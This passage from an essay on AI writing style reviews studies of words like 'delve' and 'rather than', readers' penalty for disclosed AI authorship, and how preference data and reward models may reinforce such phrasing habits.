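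The figures for AI vocabulary have been roughly flat since early 2024, but they are just as hard to interpret. Bestvater and colleagues combined 27 words and phrases, including well-known signs of AI such as "delve" and "tapestry" and ordinary words such as "key" and "significant". Increased use of the ordinary words could hide a decline in the well-known signs.

### Editing a machine's draft

Many texts are now written partly by a person and partly by a chatbot, so writers often avoid the signs of AI by editing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people writing texts in which they wanted to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows or an apology. The participants wrote some texts unaided and produced the others by editing a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini until it suited them. The researchers measured how similar the texts were in style with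 a model trained to tell authors apart.

Editing moved the drafts away from the chatbot's style and towards the participants' own. But the edited texts were still closer to the chatbot's style than to what the participants wrote alone, and they resembled one another more than the unaided texts did. The participants did not notice this, and rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than what they wrote alone.

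Some participants took out em dashes or the word "dive". Others replaced "assistance" with "help" or cut flowery phrases, and a few added clichés of their own. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may look for a handful of well-known signs and overlook the rest. They also point out that the measure may pick up features that people don't consider part of their personal style. It probably understates the participants' success too, because the unaided texts came from different tasks, and a person's apology may differ from their wedding vows even if they write both without a chatbot.

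If the suggestion is right, a writer can avoid some signs of AI writing and adopt others in the same document. For example, they may delete the dashes, keep the less familiar AI habits, and feel that the result is theirs. Most participants were content to work this way, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to do so in future when personal style mattered.

### Fear of accusation with taste unchanged

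A scientist who removes "delve" from an abstract may have come to dislike it, or may only be afraid of what a reviewer will think. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, show mathematically that the fear is enough. In their model, a writer decides how much of the work to give to a chatbot, and how far to edit out a feature that readers or software treat as a sign of AI. The writer picks the combination with the highest value of

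quality of the text − penalty if someone flags it as AI − cost of writing it oneself − cost of editing

Under the model's assumptions, removing the feature always takes more effort than it adds in quality, so nobody would do it without the penalty. Suppose the scientist thinks "delve" improves the abstract by 1 point, replacing it takes 0.5 points of effort, and a reader's suspicion subtracts 5 points. Before readers associate the word with AI, keeping it is worth 1 and replacing it is worth −0.5. Afterwards, keeping it is worth −4 and replacing it is still worth −0.5, so the scientist replaces it despite liking it as much as before.

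Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in this model, access to a chatbot can raise a writer's use of the feature but never lower it, and detection can lower it but never raise it. Together, these effects produce a rise followed by a fall. They also found that more words rose and then fell in arXiv abstracts during the chatbot era than in earlier periods of the past decade, so ordinary fashion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model also implies that detection can lead some writers to use a chatbot more, since they can edit out the parts of its output that would count against them. A fall in "delve" is therefore weak evidence that people are using AI less.

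Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with access to a chatbot, and 12 of them saw a notice that a detection tool would analyse their text. The warned and unwarned writers did not differ on any text feature Tabach measured, and most of what they submitted was the chatbot's wording. When judges had to choose which of two pieces, one from each group, a human had written, they picked the warned writer's 54% of the time, but with so few writers, one or two unusual ones could account for that. The notice also mentioned no consequences, whereas a reviewer's suspicion can have them, so this is a weak test of whether fear changes writing.

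Fear of detection is a less likely explanation for the fall of "delve" in podcasts, because listeners have little reason to suspect that a guest in a spontaneous conversation is reading out a chatbot's text. The fall suggests that speakers have come to find the word unattractive, or at least embarrassing. But someone embarrassed to say "delve" in public may not mind reading it in an answer that nobody else will see.

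For a company that trains a chatbot on preference data, it matters whether writers have only become cautious or taste has changed. If writers have only become cautious, raters choosing between two answers would still pick the one with "delve" as often as before. The old data would then still describe the raters' taste, although a user who wanted an email to send would be better off without the word. If taste has changed, the raters' choices would change too, though the word counts could look the same in either case.

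## What knowing or suspecting AI authorship does to a reader's judgement

To find out whether readers' taste has changed, researchers have to ask people to judge a text. The usual experiment gives everyone the same text and varies only what they believe about its author. Because the words are identical, a lower rating from people who think a machine wrote the text must come from that belief. This drop in rating is the authorship penalty.

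Readers can also like a text less for other reasons. They can find a phrase annoying without wondering who wrote it. Repetition alone can spoil a phrase they used to like, an effect known as satiation. A newer text may also be worse than an older one.

### One paragraph, several readings

Suppose Anna and Ben read a travel article that contains the phrase "delve into a rich tapestry of flavours". Anna has never come across a chatbot, and Ben uses one every day.

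- Anna reads the paragraph with no information about its author and gives it 5 out of 7. She gives 6 to a version that says "try the local food" instead. The difference is dislike of the phrase itself, because she can't associate it with a machine.
- Anna reads the original a hundred times, and her rating sinks to 3. That is satiation.
- Ben sees a label naming ChatGPT as the author and gives the paragraph 4. If the label had named a journalist, he would have given it 5. That is the authorship penalty.
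- None of these falls reflects a decline in quality, because the paragraph never changed. To detect a decline, a researcher would have to show Anna a paragraph from a newer model and find that she rated it below 5 on first reading.

Ben's rating is hard to interpret when he reads the paragraph without a label. If he gives it 4, he may have recognized the style as AI and marked it down for that, or he may be tired of "tapestry" after seeing it in a hundred other texts. Blind comparisons, in which people choose between two texts without being told who wrote them, don't solve this because Ben can still guess.

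### What a label does to the rating

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of label experiments, 16 studies run between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. Most participants read a poem or short story by ChatGPT. Some saw a label attributing it to AI, and others saw one naming a person, usually a participant in an earlier study. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A trade-press summary, *The authenticity penalty*, reports a negative and statistically significant effect in 14 of the 16 experiments and a pooled Cohen's d of 0.24.

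Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.24 means that a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group is higher than one from the "AI" group about 57% of the time. This effect is small, but larger than the raters' preference for abstracts rich in words like "delve", which Juzek and Ward measured at 52.4%.

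Raj and colleagues tried several ways to remove the penalty for stories labelled as AI-written, but none worked reliably. They changed the narrator from "I" to "she", replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, had participants first read an article about AI's emotional abilities, and gave the AI a name and a picture. The penalty also appeared with prize-winning stories by human authors, so ChatGPT's prose was not the cause. Raj pointed out in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments did not measure how good AI writing is, since the text was the same under both labels.

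The researchers think readers devalue the stories because they seem less authentic. Participants who saw the AI label gave lower ratings for authenticity, and adjusting for those ratings removed about nine tenths of the penalty. But the same people made both judgements, so someone who disliked a story for another reason may also have called it inauthentic. Participants may also have taken "inauthentic" to mean little more than that no person wrote the story.

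Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that naming an AI as the author did not reliably lower a story's ratings. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then showed each participant one of two 200-word stories by Anthropic's Claude. The author line named either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or Claude, or was missing. After the researchers excluded people who could not remember the label or answer a question about the story, 254 participants remained. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences could easily be due to chance.

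The experiment was too small to contradict Raj and colleagues. The difference between the two labels was a d of about 0.14, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the AI label to a penalty of about 0.45. Todasco and Cesare accept that the true penalty could be zero. With about 80 people per label, an experiment has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.24, and an 80% chance would require about 270 per label. The low rating for the stories without a label is harder to explain, because readers who assumed a human author should have rated them about as highly as J. Taylor's.

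Another null result came from a much larger sample. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), Raj, Berg and Seamans had 1,383 people rate ChatGPT texts, half factual and half fiction, about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa. The AI label made no significant difference to either kind, although a sample that size would almost certainly have revealed an effect of 0.24. They did find a penalty of 0.14 to 0.18 for the label when 1,342 people rated poems about memory, regret and impermanence, mostly for poems in the first person.

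The penalty for AI authorship seems to be real on average but to vary between texts, for reasons that nobody has identified. When Raj and colleagues compared first-person and third-person prose, their results did not support one possible explanation, which is that readers penalize a first-person poem about regret more than a retelling of the moon landing because the poem seems to claim an experience that a machine has not had.

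The effect of an AI label also varies between readers. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written than one labelled as human-written, while enthusiasts were equally willing to recommend either. The average effect can therefore be close to zero even when there is a clear penalty among sceptics.

### When readers judge the author

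Disclosing AI authorship may matter more for a letter than for a stranger's story. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from an encyclopedia entry to a letter of thanks. GPT-4o wrote all the texts, and a researcher lightly corrected them. Participants rated the supposed author, were told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, and then rated the author again.

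Across 990 pairs of ratings, the larger the disclosed percentage of AI contribution, the more the writer's ratings for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell. Ratings for trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for messages to friends and letters of thanks or encouragement. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology to which AI had supposedly contributed 10%.

Participants rated the author rather than the text, so these falls are not quite authorship penalties. Someone may think less of a friend for sending condolences written by AI, yet still find them well written. The participants also knew what had changed between the two ratings, so they could guess what the researchers expected. This may have made the falls larger than if separate groups had seen different labels.

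In 132 of 929 comments, participants gave awkward style as a reason, often calling the text mechanical or unnatural. They had read the same words before the disclosure, so knowing the source seems to have changed what they noticed or how the text sounded to them. A complaint about style from someone who knows that AI wrote the text is therefore weak evidence that they would dislike the style without that knowledge.

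Participants who reported knowing more about AI were more tolerant of its use. The people best able to recognize machine writing may therefore mind it least, so recognizing a habit may not lead them to value it less. But familiarity doesn't seem to remove the negative reaction entirely. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Schilke and Reimann found that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI. In their experiments, trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often.

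All of these experiments measure what happens when a reader's belief about the source changes. But someone choosing between two answers in ChatGPT already knows that a machine wrote both. If this knowledge lowers both scores by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the choice that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The authorship penalty could therefore be real and not show up in preference data. It would affect the choice only if one answer sounded more like a machine than the other and the rater marked it down for that, which experiments that label whole texts cannot test.

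### When disappointment comes first

Outside experiments, readers often have no label and must rely on suspicion. In *LLM Voice* (2026), the software developer Martin Fowler describes a growing feeling, as he reads a post, that a language model wrote it. He often can't say why, but his desire to read on fades, sometimes to the point of revulsion. The five-step argument assumes the same order, with recognition coming before the loss of interest.

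Book reviews suggest that readers often judge a book first and suspect AI afterwards. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked a sample by hand. The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

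These 38 reviewers complained much more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation. They often express disappointment first and then offer AI as the reason. One called a guide to a security certificate "Vague and useless" and then asked whether a chatbot had written it. Another suggested that the writing in such a guide might be the result of AI, careless editing, or an author whose first language was not English.

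Dibia also classified the main evidence in 36 of the reviews, leaving out two that turned out not to mention AI authorship at all:

| Main evidence for AI authorship | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Difference from the author's usual style | 1 |

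Two of the accusations must be false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia thinks the reviewers were reinterpreting writing they found poor. They may instead have noticed a habit they now associate with ChatGPT and disliked the books because of it. That would fit the assumed order, in which readers recognise the style first and then dislike the writing. The only evidence for Dibia's explanation is the reviewers' wording. One of them complained that the book was extremely thin before comparing its explanations to ChatGPT's.

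Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about gardening, history or self-help. Readers in every category are disappointed by shallow books, and seeing AI as the subject seems to prompt them to blame AI. But books about AI may also contain more AI-generated text. Dibia could not measure this, though reviewers were considerably more suspicious of self-published books than of those from established publishers.

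The analysis covers only critical reviews, so it can't show how many readers suspected AI but enjoyed a book anyway. The most frequently accused book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had an average rating of 4.1 stars, even though 9 of the 18 critical reviews in the sample said that AI had written it.

If readers are often disappointed before they suspect AI, a correlation between low ratings and complaints that a text "sounds like AI" does not establish that readers mark texts down because they think AI wrote them. Thin content could cause both. An experiment could test whether disappointment prompts suspicion or suspicion lowers ratings by giving people some chapters that differ only in substance and others that differ only in style, then asking who wrote them and how good they are. The two effects may also reinforce each other, as when a weak first chapter makes a reader suspect AI and the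 suspicion then lowers their opinion of the second.

### Experts who preferred the polished version

People who say they dislike AI writing may still prefer it when nobody tells them which text is AI-written. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) took passages from research papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5 improve them, using prompts that colleagues and students said they often used. Twenty researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, each compared 20 pairs without being told which version was the original.

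On the whole, the researchers found the AI-improved passages clearer (d = 0.38), more exciting (d = 0.26) and very slightly more authentic (d = 0.12). The difference in trustworthiness was too small to be reliable. In interviews afterwards, five of the experts were generally negative about AI writing. Most interviewees had tried to guess which version came from AI, using signs such as repetitive vocabulary and punctuation, but they were not very sure of their guesses.

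The favourable ratings are an average over all 20 experts, while the negative attitudes come from five of them. Some experts clearly favoured the human originals on trustworthiness and authenticity, and the five may have been among them. The ratings therefore do not establish that these five liked what they claimed to dislike. Miletić and Falk had also removed pairs with obvious traces of AI before the experiment, so the result shows that experts can like a model's polish when its source is uncertain, but not how they would react to a passage full of well-known signs.

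### Is it reasonable to discount polish?

A reader who likes a polished email less after learning that a chatbot wrote it may be prejudiced, since the words have not changed. But they may also have learned something about the sender. Economists call an action a signal when its cost makes it informative about the person who takes it, and the case for discounting AI polish is a signalling argument:

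1. Before chatbots, polished prose took effort, and careful writers were more likely to produce it than careless ones.
2. A reader could therefore learn something about a writer's care from the polish.
3. A chatbot now supplies polish to anyone at almost no cost.
4. Careful and careless writers therefore produce it about equally often.
5. A reader who wants to know how careful the writer is should no longer give any weight to polish.

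Suppose half of all job applicants are careful. Without chatbots, 80% of the careful applicants and 20% of the careless ones send a polished letter, so a polished letter comes from a careful applicant 80% of the time. If chatbots raise both figures to 90%, a polished letter comes from a careful applicant only 50% of the time, and polish no longer helps the employer tell the two groups apart.

This justifies ignoring polish. Paul Graham goes further and holds it against the sender when he stops reading an email that sounds like AI. That is justified only if careless people are also more likely to use a chatbot in a recognizable way. If half of applicants are careful, and 30% of them send a letter in a recognizable chatbot style compared with 60% of careless applicants, such a letter reduces the chance that its sender is careful from 50% to 33%. Whether careless people do this more often is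 an empirical question, and the answer could change as more careful people use chatbots.

Cover letters provide some evidence for the argument. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications on the freelancing site Freelancer.com. Before chatbots became available, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job. Afterwards they no longer were, as one would expect if tailoring had stopped being informative.

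Readers who don't suspect AI still judge writers by their prose. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs about politics and also edited AI-generated versions until these reflected their opinions. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. They rated the AI-assisted ones 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on scales from 0 to 100, and thought the writers were better educated.

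The assistance helped weak writers most. Writers whose own paragraphs put them at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. As a result, the standard deviation of apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. AI assistance therefore made writers harder to tell apart, as the fourth premise requires, but most of the differences remained. The fifth premise describes what a well-informed reader should do, and these readers had no reason to do it.

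People also use effort to judge the work itself, which Kruger and colleagues called the effort heuristic in 2004. Todasco and Cesare asked their participants how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. Participants who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, with a correlation of 0.29. But if apparent effort strongly influenced enjoyment, cutting it by a factor of more than 20 should have reduced the ratings far more than it did. Perhaps people who enjoy a story assume it took a long time to write.

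Effort also doesn't explain why Raj and colleagues found the same penalty for stories attributed to a person working with AI as for stories attributed to AI alone. A person working with AI presumably puts in more effort than AI alone, so readers should have penalized the collaboration less. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, the penalty did grow with AI's share, but participants saw an exact percentage and were judging a person. Readers of fiction may care more about whether AI was involved at all.

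Discounting polish can also be unfair to people who have good reasons to use a chatbot. Fowler's friend Jim Highsmith relies on one to keep writing despite Parkinson's disease, and Fowler gladly puts up with the style to continue learning from him. Some of Fowler's colleagues use AI to translate their work into English, though he would prefer a person's clunky English to smooth AI prose. The polish doesn't suggest carelessness in either case, and a reader who stops at the first sign of AI misses what the writer had to say. Readers also misjudge who used AI, so they are sometimes unfair to people who did all the work themselves.

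The signalling argument concerns what a text reveals about its writer, which is often irrelevant when somebody asks a chatbot a question. A user who wants to understand a contract has no human author to assess, and a clear explanation is equally useful however long it took to write. The user may still have treated polished prose as a sign that an answer was reliable. Learning that chatbots write just as fluently when they are wrong gives them good reason to stop doing so, but it doesn't give them a reason to enjoy the prose less.

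## Disliking a phrase and suspecting its source: the case of "rather than"

Labels on whole texts cannot show whether people dislike a phrase because they recognize it as AI writing. Researchers need to ask separately whether the phrase annoys a reader and whether the reader thinks AI wrote the text. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, asked both questions about "rather than" in research papers on natural language processing (NLP), their own field.

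"Rather than" is a far more ordinary phrase than "delve". Scientists have always needed to say that they chose one alternative and rejected another, as in "we report medians rather than means", so a reader could object to only some uses of the phrase.

### A phrase that became seven times as common

Zamaraeva and colleagues counted "rather than" in 4,744 papers from 2019 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and in 1,821 papers in the same format posted to arXiv between January and September 2026. Its frequency rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%. "Instead of", which has a similar meaning, became rarer, so a greater need to contrast things does not explain the rise.

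They also gave the titles and abstracts of 400 of these papers to three OpenAI models and asked for the full text. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" in every paper, about twice per 1,000 words. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used it about as rarely as human authors did in 2019. Three recent Claude models used it at roughly the same rate as authors in 2026, many of whom probably wrote with a chatbot's help. Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge that Claude drafted much of their own text and that they removed ten instances of "rather than" by hand.

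### Which uses annoy

Two of the researchers, whom the paper calls A1 and A2, labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase from 2019 and 2026 as legitimate, annoying or unsure. They saw the uses in random order and were not shown the paper or year each came from. A1 found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and A2 found 8.3%. Of the 248 uses from 2019, A1 found four annoying and A2 found none.

If A1 and A2 had simply grown tired of the phrase, the old uses should have annoyed them too, so something about the 2026 sentences must have caused the difference. The annotators may have guessed the year of some sentences, since one about a recent model cannot date from 2019, and they expected the newer uses to annoy them more. But they labelled hundreds of 2026 uses as legitimate, so guessing the year did not by itself determine their labels.

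The two annotators seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. Of the 2026 uses, 116 annoyed at least one of them and 13 annoyed both. If they had chosen independently at the same rates, they would have overlapped on about six. Most of the uses that annoyed A2 did not annoy A1, so A2 was not simply more tolerant than A1. When some sentences were repeated later in the task, each annotator agreed with their own earlier label more often than with the other's, so carelessness explains only part of the disagreement.

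Other researchers have had the same difficulty with "slop", a common insult for AI writing. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), pairs of annotators agreed only weakly on whether a text was slop. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) reports their Cohen's kappa as between −0.15 and 0.29, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A1 and A2 reached 0.18.

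Another NLP researcher, A5, reacted quite differently. A5 labelled 51 of the sentences and found 12 of the 16 from 2019 annoying, along with 17 of the 26 in the random sample from 2026. Zamaraeva and colleagues left these labels out of their main results and report them in an appendix. So few labels from one person prove little, but A5 seems to dislike the phrase whatever its date. The contrast between the two periods therefore rests on two readers, both of whom co-wrote the study.

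### From one use in ten to half of all papers

A use that annoys a reader one time in ten may seem harmless, but a typical 2026 paper contains several. Suppose each use annoys a given reader with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a single use does not annoy is 1 − p, and the chance that none of k uses does is (1 − p)^k. The chance that a paper contains at least one annoying use is therefore

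1 − (1 − p)^k

For A1, p is 0.115. The median 2026 paper has six uses, so the chance that at least one would annoy A1 is 1 − 0.885⁶, or 52%. From each paper's actual number of uses, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy A1 and 42% contain one that would annoy A2. The figure for 2019 papers is about 1%.

This effect arose because authors now use the phrase more often and a larger share of their uses annoys A1. Greater frequency alone would not have been enough. If only 1.6% of the 2026 uses had annoyed A1, as in 2019, a paper with six uses would contain an annoying one only 9% of the time.

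The formula could overestimate if authors who use the phrase heavily also used it more carefully. They do not seem to, since both annotators found 12% of the uses annoying in the papers that use it most. But the uses that annoyed A2 were concentrated in certain papers. Among papers with several labelled uses, there were 24 pairs of annoying uses from the same paper, compared with about six expected by chance. When annoying uses cluster, fewer papers contain one, so A2's 42% is probably too high. Both figures also come from people who were looking for annoying sentences, and someone reading a paper for its results may overlook many of them.

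### Whether suspicion explains the annoyance

A1 and A2 also read short passages from the same papers and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. A1 suspected a model in 47% of the 2026 passages and A2 in 27%. They hardly ever suspected one in the few passages from 2019.

If suspicion caused the annoyance, the papers that read as machine-written should also contain more annoying uses. The correlation between the two was −0.01 for A1 and 0.18 for A2. A2's annoyance also correlated with A1's suspicions, at 0.21. Even the positive correlations are weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation. Other known signs of AI writing near the phrase, such as the style words that became common after ChatGPT, did not make a use more annoying to either annotator.

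Two other readers, A3 and A5, judged whether a language model had written each of 303 passages. About two thirds of the passages contained "rather than", and the rest came from the same papers but had no such contrast. The table gives the share of passages that each reader thought a model had probably or certainly written.

| Source of the passage | A3, with "rather than" | A3, without | A5, with "rather than" | A5, without |
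|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 41% | 21% | 24% | 11% |
| 2026 papers | 48% | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Papers written by GPT models | 37% | 22% | 43% | 22% |

A3 and A5 were both suspicious of passages containing "rather than" about twice as often as passages without it, even when the passage came from 2019 and the suspicion had to be wrong. The phrase is therefore a socially marked feature for them. Yet neither could tell the GPT papers from the 2019 papers better than chance. The phrase could not have helped them do so, because the researchers had chosen passages containing it from every source. The result shows that A3 and A5 found nothing else in a few sentences that let them identify the models' writing.

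These findings make the fourth step of the argument, that people value a habit less once they recognize it, harder to accept as a general rule. A1 knew the phrase's reputation and was studying it, but found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. A5 found three quarters of the 2019 uses annoying but suspected a model in only a quarter of the 2019 passages containing the phrase. The two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that A5 can dislike the phrase without believing a model wrote the sentence.

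The test could still have missed an effect of suspicion. Most of the passages that A1 and A2 judged did not include the sentence they had labelled, so the comparison shows whether the paper seemed machine-written but reveals little about any suspicion the sentence itself aroused. Knowing the phrase's reputation could also have lowered their opinion of every use by a similar amount, which comparing uses would not reveal. If so, the effect was too small to make them label more than a handful of the 2019 uses annoying. "Delve" might give a different result, because a rare word is easier to notice and has fewer uses that readers would consider necessary.

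### What the annoying uses have in common

Annoying and legitimate uses differed most clearly in how they presented the rejected alternative. GPT-6-sol rated how favourably each sentence presented its two alternatives, from −2 to +2, without seeing the labels. In the uses that annoyed A1, the affirmed alternative scored 2.21 points higher than the rejected one, compared with 0.86 in legitimate uses. For A2, the figures were 1.62 and 0.94. Zamaraeva and colleagues had recorded their prediction beforehand, and a second model's ratings of a sample gave the same result.

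"Meaningful signals rather than artifacts" makes the first option sound good and the second sound bad, since nobody wants artifacts, while "medians rather than means" is neutral. In about a fifth of legitimate uses, the writer presented the rejected option as the better one, for example by admitting that a fuller experiment would have been better. These uses seldom annoyed readers.

Readers may also object when the rejected alternative is a straw man, a position that no competent researcher would defend. To test this, Zamaraeva and colleagues compared each annotator's annoyance labels with other people's judgements of which sentences contained straw men. A3 and A4 (a reader who had not labelled annoyance) found straw men in 34% of the uses that annoyed A1 and 18% of those that A1 considered legitimate. But the four people who judged straw men differed widely, finding between 7 and 42 in the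 same 151 sentences. The instructions may also have drawn the annotators' attention to straw men, because the example of an annoying use contrasted reliable results with unreliable ones.

Other annoying uses were disavowals, in which authors decline a stronger claim that they had not made, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a set that mixed published papers with GPT papers, A1 found 52% of disavowals annoying, compared with 9% of other uses, and A2 found 21% and 5% annoying. In the original 1,000 sentences, the difference for A2 was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers had defined the category only after reading labelled examples. Still, in two later sets, they found no disavowals among the 90 uses they checked from 2019, while about one in ten of those from 2026 were disavowals.

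Revision seems to add disavowals. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-4o review each machine-written paper, then told the model that wrote the paper to respond to the criticism. The model may add disavowals in response to complaints of overclaiming, though nobody has tested this. None of the 31 uses of "rather than" from GPT-5.6-sol's first drafts annoyed A1, but 12 of the 36 from its revised papers did. The same model wrote both versions, so the source cannot explain the difference. Disavowals cannot explain everything either, because they became more common when GPT-6-sol revised its papers, but A1 found the uses in those revisions no more annoying.

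Peng and colleagues found a related fault in the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". They checked whether the context gave any reason to reject X. For example, "the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk" is a useful answer to a user who has said that a faster processor did not help, but the reference to the processor is unnecessary if nobody has mentioned it. Of 307 uses by commercial models, 52.8% were accurate but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of 33 uses by people. They did not study whether readers minded the unnecessary uses.

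People could dislike all of these habits in a human author. A1 and A2, at least, seem annoyed more by how writers use the phrase than by where it comes from. The 2026 papers could annoy them more even if their taste has not changed since 2019.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In the preference data used in training, answers that contain "rather than" tend to be preferred. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared answers with and without the phrase in four public datasets, adjusting for length. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, where people made the choices, the phrase multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.37 and 1.24, so it would beat an otherwise equal answer 58% and 55% of the time. In the third dataset, where GPT-4o made the choices, the phrase multiplied the odds by only 1.09. In the fourth, where GPT-4 did, it gave no advantage.

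By the same calculation as for "delve", again with a β of 0.1, odds of 1.37 would raise a model's use of the phrase from 5% of its answers to 55%. This assumes that raters responded to the phrase itself, but they may instead have preferred the careful, detailed answers in which it tends to occur.

Minimal pairs, versions of a text that differ only in the feature under study, come closer to isolating the effect of the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from the papers and used four open reward models to score each one with and without its "rather than" clause. The version with the clause scored higher in 76% to 89% of cases. Much of this was because the models scored longer sentences higher. But when another clause of the same length replaced the contrast, the original still scored higher 67% to 71% of the time. In three of the four models, clauses that annoyed A1 raised the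 score more than clauses A1 found legitimate. Those models showed no such difference for A2.

Peng and colleagues found the same insensitivity to context. Three of their five reward models usually preferred "not X, but Y" to the reordered "Y, not X", even where the correction was unnecessary. They also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare answers with and without the rejected alternative. It preferred the answers with the alternative to the same degree whether or not the context called for it. In one answer about Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the rejected alternative was that he won because he finally won. Claude called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but chose it because it read well.

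Asking a model to be honest can also encourage contrasts. UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, randomly assigned different instructions to the models that wrote its answers. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and those of "not X but Y" by 34%. It lowered the odds of "not only X but Y", which strengthens a claim, by 32%. The random assignment makes this good evidence that the instruction caused these changes, but the models date from 2023 and were given the instruction when they were writing, not during training.

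Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training produced the habit of writing "rather than", because naming a cruder claim and rejecting it is an easy way to appear careful. The best available test does not support this. They had Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training, write papers from 2026 titles. It used "rather than" 0.44 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 times after preference training and 0.21 times in the final version. With 2019 titles, the rate was below 0.1 at every stage. The papers were short and contained few uses, so the test could have missed a small effect. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin construction they studied became more common during Tülu 3's preference training, so the result may depend on the construction, the language or the task.

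Cybernetic Forests' *It's not just data, it's post training* offers a different explanation for the related phrase "it's not X, it's Y". According to Zamaraeva and colleagues' summary, it attributes the phrase to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Tülu 3's last training stage uses this method, and it did not make "rather than" more common either. The models that produce "rather than" heavily are commercial, and their preference data and training objectives are not public.

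### A cost that no single comparison shows

Raters reward a phrase that annoys A1 and A2, but the two groups were reading different things. The raters compared answers to general requests, while A1 and A2 judged scientific prose, where readers expect neutrality. A contrast that seems considerate in a chatbot's advice can sound like salesmanship in a research paper.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest another reason, that the phrase's drawback appears only over many uses. The formula for annoying papers does not establish this by itself. If each use brought a small benefit nine times in ten and a small annoyance one time in ten, both would grow with the number of uses, and a judgement of one use would also be right for a hundred. For raters to miss the drawback, repetition must change the balance between benefit and annoyance.

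That could happen if only the first use of the phrase makes the author seem careful. Suppose the first "rather than" in a text adds 0.3 points to its score, later ones add nothing, and each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying the reader, which subtracts 1 point. On average, a text with one use gains 0.3 − 0.115, or about 0.19, so raters would prefer it to a text with none about 55% of the time. A text with eight uses loses 0.62. The numbers are invented, but raters who see short answers can in this way teach a model a habit that makes its long texts worse.

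A rater can notice repetition within a long answer, but not across answers. If raters slightly prefer "rather than" wherever they see it, a chatbot that uses it in every answer will win more comparisons than one that uses it in one answer out of ten, although its regular users may tire of it within a week. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying a user, someone who reads forty uses in that week has a 99% chance of being annoyed at least once.

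Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that identifying a tic requires repeated observation. Roongta and colleagues apply this by giving each model the same writing task up to ten times. One of their measures is how often a model's answers begin with the same five words. If the most common opening appears in four of ten answers, its share is 0.4. The share would be 0.1 even if all ten openings differed, so they subtract 0.1 and rescale, which gives (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.33. A single answer has no such score, and a rater comparing two of the answers could find both openings good.

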